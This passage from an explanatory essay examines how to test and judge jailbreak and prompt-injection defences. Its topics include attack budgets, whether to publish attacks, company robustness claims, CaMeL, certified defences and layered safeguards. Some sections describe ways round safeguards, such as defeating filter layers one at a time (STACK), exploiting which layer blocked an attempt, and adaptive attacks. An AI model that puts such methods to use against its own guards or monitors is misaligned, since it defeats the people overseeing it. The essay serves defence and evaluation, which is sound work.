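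| Part | Messages | Error it guards against | Main cost besides messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems in five wordings | 500 | Judging the guard on one lucky wording | Checking that every wording keeps its meaning |
| Matched harmless requests | 500 | Rewarding a guard that blocks everything | Agreeing where a hint becomes a solution |
| 20 published templates on all 100 problems | 2,000 | Missing an old weakness that an update has reopened | Replacing templates as they age |
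| Tuned attacker on 40 problems, three runs | up to 24,000 | Mistaking resistance to known attacks for resistance to new ones | Running the attacking model, and skilled people to set it up |
| Ten held-out templates on 40 problems | 400 | Rewarding a guard that has learned the published templates | Paying the outside team and keeping the templates secret |

The total is up to 27,400 messages, and the tuned attacker sends 88% of them. The company could run the other parts every week and the tuned attacker only before a major release. It should also run everything at least once without the guard, to see how much protection the tutor provides by itself.

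That comparison also helps to interpret the held-out templates. Suppose that on the same 40 problems, both sets of templates succeed 60% of the time without the guard, but with it the published templates succeed 1% of the time and the held-out ones 20%. The two sets were equally strong against the tutor alone, so the guard has probably learned to recognise the published templates or others like them.

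The tuned attacker is the hardest part to repeat. Franco's study found an ASR of 8.2% on Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.7% on the older Fable 5 across the two attacks that both models faced. But Franco had switched to a newer attacking model between the two rounds, so part of the difference may come from a better attacker. The maths company should use an attacking model with downloadable weights and keep a copy, along with its instructions and settings. When that model becomes too weak to be a fair test, the company can run it and its replacement on the same version of the guard to see how much of any change comes from the attacker.

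Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend a similar mixture for security tests in general, combining a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time with a second set that changes as new weaknesses are discovered. They compare it to a consumer price index, which statisticians update as people's shopping changes.

### Publishing the attacks or keeping them private

If a tester publishes the attacks, outsiders can check that they work and that the scoring is right, and small companies can use them to improve their own products. But criminals can use them too, and once developers have trained on them, a good score is weaker evidence of robustness.

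Pfister and colleagues published their Gandalf prompts under a licence that forbids attacking a system without its owner's consent. A licence like this gives honest researchers clear rules but won't stop criminals.

Gray Swan was more cautious about what it released after a prompt-injection competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models. According to Dziemian (2026) in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, anyone can download the scenarios and the judging system. The published attacks include 95 that had beaten an open model but none of the closed ones. American and British government testers receive all the data, while AI companies receive the attacks on their own models and on open ones. Gray Swan holds back the rest for future tests and plans to update the benchmark every quarter.

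The competition's results suggest that some attacks are more dangerous to publish than others. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust of the 13 models, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. Attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Publishing an attack that beats the strongest model could therefore put most other products at risk.

Keeping attacks secret has its own drawback, because the public has to trust whoever holds them. According to Inspect Evals, American and British government testers have better attacks for AgentDojo than the one Inspect Evals includes, but outsiders can't run them. Publishing does less harm to benchmarks with a live attacker. Jain and colleagues released their scenarios, code and transcripts, and a developer who trains on the old transcripts will still face new attacks in the next test, although the model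 may learn the scenarios.

The maths company could publish its problems, wordings, harmless requests and scoring program, along with the 20 templates already public. The outside team would keep its ten templates private and publish them once it had written replacements. Other people could then check last year's score, but would have to trust this year's.

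## What evidence supports a claim that a defence is robust

Suppose the maths company's guard does well in all these tests, and the company wants to tell schools that the guard is robust. The company could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The guard blocks known attacks | A list of the attacks, and how often each got through in a stated number of attempts | A listed attack that gets through more often than the company said |
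| The guard withstood a stated attacker | The attacker's knowledge, access and budget, and the results of several complete runs | New runs of the same attack that succeed more often than those results allow |
| Breaking the guard costs at least a stated amount | A serious search for cheaper attacks by people using different methods | One cheaper attack |
| The guard rules out a class of attacks by design | A definition of the class, an argument that no attack in it can work, and a check that the software matches the argument | One attack in the class that works |

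The claim about a stated attacker describes a past test. If someone breaks the guard next year with a better method, the company's account of its test will still be true, but schools will have less reason to care about it. A minimum cost is a much stronger claim because it covers every method of attack, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Testing can't prove a claim that broad, which is why FAR.AI's $14,000 figure applies only to someone who searches FAR.AI's collection of parts at random. A guarantee by design can also cover unknown methods, but only for harms that someone can define exactly.

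### How AI companies word their claims

In 2026 a jailbreak of Anthropic's models prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Claude Fable 5 returned in July, it had a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". Anyone who has the technique can check this claim, but it doesn't cover other techniques, and the percentage alone doesn't show what happens when someone sends the same attack a hundred times.

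OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol". It reports that, on a set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%.

Such a comparison is fair only if the attacks suit both models equally. OpenAI based its overall claim partly on retests of earlier jailbreaks, which were developed against older models. Jain and colleagues found that replayed attacks worked far less often on models other than the one they had beaten, so some of the apparent improvement could come from the age of the attacks. The new automated attacks that OpenAI's internal attackers ran on Astra are better evidence.

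A developer can also cite an unsuccessful search for attacks as evidence. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a report on its tests of the model), published in September 2026, Anthropic states that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The strength of such evidence depends on how hard people looked. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using 700,000 hours of graphics processor time to search for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years on a single processor. This was a serious search, but an outsider may need far less time to find a jailbreak that it missed.

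People also disagree about whether a claim has been refuted. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Such disputes are hard to settle afterwards. If one side counts any answer on a forbidden subject as a jailbreak and the other counts only an answer that gives real help, both can be right about the same conversation. A developer can avoid many such disputes by stating in advance which requests count, how much detail makes an answer harmful and which safeguards must be on.

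### Evidence on the newest models

Published tests of the newest models differ in which safeguards were on, who did the testing, whether the attacks were tuned and how many attempts the attacker had.

Jailbreak test results for Anthropic's models can depend on which safeguards are in place. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has extra cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A jailbreak test of Mythos therefore doesn't cover the extra safeguards in Fable. The system prompt can also change the result. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but Anthropic found that the safety instructions used on its own website made these responses less frequent. Someone using the model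 through another company's application might not get those instructions.

Testing a model with its surrounding safeguards switched off can reveal faults that a test of the complete product would miss. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes tests of the model with and without the classifiers that OpenAI runs around it. One benchmark contained requests for help with evading screening. With the full safeguards on, every version refused these requests. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused, unlike earlier models. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

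SecureBio had 18 days between getting access and delivering its final report, and it had the updated versions for only the last seven. That is enough time to run benchmarks, but a short time for a thorough jailbreak search.

OpenAI itself found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and then changed their refusal boundaries, according to the system card's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards, credits OpenAI for saying so plainly and considers the problem partly fixed. The claim that GPT-6 Astra was more robust than its predecessor therefore can't be assumed to hold for GPT-6.2, and each version needs its own tests.

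OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static jailbreaks, jailbreaks over several turns and prompt injection. This separation is useful because Cisco found that some models resist attacks in a single message much better than attacks spread over a conversation.

Anthropic reported in its June system card that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a marketing agency's summary of the card, also cites a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks, with 200 attempts per scenario. That could be the share of scenarios that attackers broke within 200 attempts, which would be an extremely good result for the defence. It could also be the share of single attempts that succeeded, in which case the share of scenarios broken could be as high as 1 − (1 − 0.0041)²⁰⁰, or about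 56%.

The Gemini 4 figures given earlier come from testers outside Google. Gray Swan's tracker covers jailbreaks of Gemini 4 Neon, and the agent-swarm study covers injections against Gemini 4 Argon. The swarm study is more informative about determined attackers, because its attacks were tuned and run at more than one budget. But none of these results supports a ranking of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The tests cover different harms, attackers and safeguards, and a high figure may only mean that the tester tried harder.

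### A guarantee by design

The robustness claim for CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, is of the fourth kind. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues assume that an attacker may always be able to fool the model, so they surround it with ordinary software that limits what a fooled model can do.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he wanted, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the notes of their last meeting. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

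1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request but none of the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the notes and extracts the two items. It has no tools, so it can only return values to the program.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with the people allowed to read it, and carries the labels over to anything computed from that value.
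4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. For example, the policy might let the assistant send a document only to people who already have access to it, and otherwise ask the user.

An instruction planted in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing that instruction. Databases use a similar protection when they fix the structure of a query before adding what a customer typed.

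Even if the steps are fixed, an attacker who can edit the notes could replace Bob's address with their own, and the unchanged program would send the document to the attacker. The labels are there to stop this. The attacker isn't among the document's permitted readers, so the policy blocks the email or asks the user about it.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add actions to the program or send labelled data where the policy forbids. Unlike an attack success rate, this guarantee holds for any injection and any model, provided that the interpreter has no bugs and the policies are good. A policy that is too loose lets data leak, and users get into the habit of clicking "yes" if a policy requires their approval too often.

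With CaMeL, text in a review can still make the quarantined model write a flattering summary of it, because this changes no action. A program's behaviour can also leak information. For example, if a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a private number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting visits. CaMeL has a stricter mode that tracks some of these indirect effects, but it doesn't prevent every such leak. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it doesn't protect against jailbreaks.

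CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The average loss of seven points is modest, but the loss is larger for tasks that can't be planned in advance.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the next click usually depends on what has just appeared. The planning model wrote a complete plan in advance, with branches for the different things the agent might see. This kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The defence guaranteed that planted instructions could not add actions, but an attacker could still change what was on the screen so that the agent took the wrong branch of its plan. The guarantee did not cover the choice between permitted branches.

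### What certified defences prove

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof about every input within a stated distance of a given one. In image recognition, a well-known method called randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture and uses the label that the classifier gives most often. If that label wins on a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, then no change smaller than

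R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the amount of noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. The developer has to estimate p from a sample, so the proof holds with high confidence instead of complete certainty.

Some text defences have similar proofs. Erase-and-check, which Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), protects against suffixes of up to d tokens. It deletes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to d. A filter checks the original and every shortened version, and the system blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has added a suffix of at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the request without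 the suffix. So if the filter always flags that request on its own, the system will block it with any such suffix, however long the attacker spent searching for one.

The proof doesn't cover a suffix of d + 1 tokens or a request put in the past tense. It also gives no guarantee if the filter misses the plain request. Checking more versions gives the filter more chances to block a harmless prompt by mistake.

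### Why such proofs are hard to extend

Rando and colleagues argue that problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the earlier problems with image models. Their argument helps explain why guarantees cover so little of what people want from language models.

The limit on pixel changes was artificial, but it gave researchers a minimum standard. A classifier that fails when the picture barely changes is clearly not robust. Text has no obvious equivalent, and it isn't even clear what should count as an attack. For example, if a user types something harmful and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but the user has learned nothing new.

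Without an exact definition of harm, a program searching for the worst input has no exact quantity to maximise. Rando and colleagues observed in 2025 that people still found better attacks than programs did. That gap may have narrowed since, because the agents in *Claudini* now design attack algorithms themselves, though they work towards substitutes for harm, such as a fixed target output. The lack of an exact definition also makes defences hard to assess. Training on known attacks, training on disturbances inside the model, external classifiers and random changes to the input are all reasonable to try, but nobody can calculate how much security any of them provides.

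Evaluations are also less reliable, partly because companies update closed models without saying so. Someone who repeats a test and gets a different result may not know whether the first tester made a mistake or the model changed.

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers state whether they aim to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. For the latter, they favour small, exactly defined problems. CaMeL shows the benefit of this approach, because software can check a rule about who may receive a document. Software can't check a rule that no answer may help a criminal, because that depends on the answer's meaning and on what the reader does with it. A guarantee by design is therefore much easier to give for some prompt injections than for jailbreaks.

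### Secure, or expensive to break

When there is no proof, researchers disagree about how much resistance a defence needs to count as robust. Nasr and colleagues take the strict view that a defence isn't robust if any version of their attack loop beats it. They borrow this standard from cryptography, where a proof of security has to cover every possible attacker within a stated limit on computing power. They still accept a defence if beating it would take more computing power than current technology can provide.

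This standard is most justified when a single successful attack does great damage or when attackers share their methods. One expert can spend a week on a jailbreak and post it online, where others can use it without repeating the work. A weak defence can also do harm if people trust it. A company that believes a filter has solved prompt injection may give its assistant access to payments and private mail, which it would otherwise have kept separate.

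The opposite view is that a defence can be worth having even if an expert can break it. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers that screen the input, the model's reasoning and its output, using both the text and the model's internal signals. OpenAI combines the model's refusals with classifiers, and later detects misuse and acts against the people responsible. It is also more cautious with accounts it considers higher risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, extends the same principle from the research stage, where sandboxes contain a model, to public release.

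Layered defences work best against people who need many answers, because a customer who keeps failing may lose their account. OpenAI also argues that a harmful project involves a chain of steps, with a barrier at each. Suppose a project needs ten answers and the company has a 50% chance of noticing each request. If those chances are independent, the probability of getting all ten answers unnoticed is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, even though each barrier is poor on its own.

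This argument fails for a model with downloadable weights, because nobody is monitoring the attacker's account. Timm and colleagues also point out that an attacker stopped by one model can switch to another, so misuse is only as hard as it is on the least defended model capable of the task. Safeguards can also interfere with harmless work. OpenAI accepts this about GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards, which it says block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models.

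The right standard depends on the harm. If a defence stops 99% of attempts at petty fraud, it prevents most of the damage even if experts get through. That reasoning is much weaker for biological weapons, where the one person who gets through could cause most of the damage. In either case, a company can honestly say that its layers of defence make attacks harder, as long as it says for whom and by how much, but Nasr and colleagues object to calling this robustness.

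### Whether layers fail independently

Timm and colleagues compare layered safeguards to a plane that can land after losing an engine. The comparison works if the layers fail for different reasons. For two layers, the probability that an attack gets through is

P(passes both) = P(passes the first) × P(passes the second, given that it passed the first).

Suppose a model and a classifier each let through 100 of the same 1,000 attacks. If their failures are independent, about ten attacks should pass both, but if they have the same weaknesses, all 100 might. A developer can measure the overlap by running every attack against each defence separately and counting the attacks that pass both.

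SecureBio's test gives some support to the plane comparison, because OpenAI's classifiers compensated for a version of the model that rarely refused. But an accidental fault in one layer is easier to defend against than an attacker who is trying to beat both. Carlini and Wagner had already tuned altered images to fool both a network and its detector, and UniAttack combines tricks against each layer in a single message.

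In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a model with one filter before it and another after it. Three existing attacks all failed on a set of highly dangerous requests. They then defeated the components one at a time and combined the results into a single attack, which succeeded on 71% of the requests. When they developed the attack on a different set of safeguards and transferred it, it still succeeded on 33%. Layers that appear to fail independently under fixed attacks can therefore lose the protection of that independence when an attacker works on them one at a time.

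A layered defence can be much easier to beat if it reveals which layer blocked an attempt. Suppose each of two layers takes about 100 random tries to beat. An attacker who sees only that the whole attempt failed must beat both at once, which takes about 100 × 100, or 10,000 tries. If the system reveals which layer blocked the attempt, the attacker can beat one and then the other in about 200 tries. A developer can make this harder by giving the same refusal after the same delay, whichever layer blocks the attempt. This won't stop someone who can practise on a copy of one of the filters, so a developer who uses a public guard model should assume that attackers have already beaten that layer separately.
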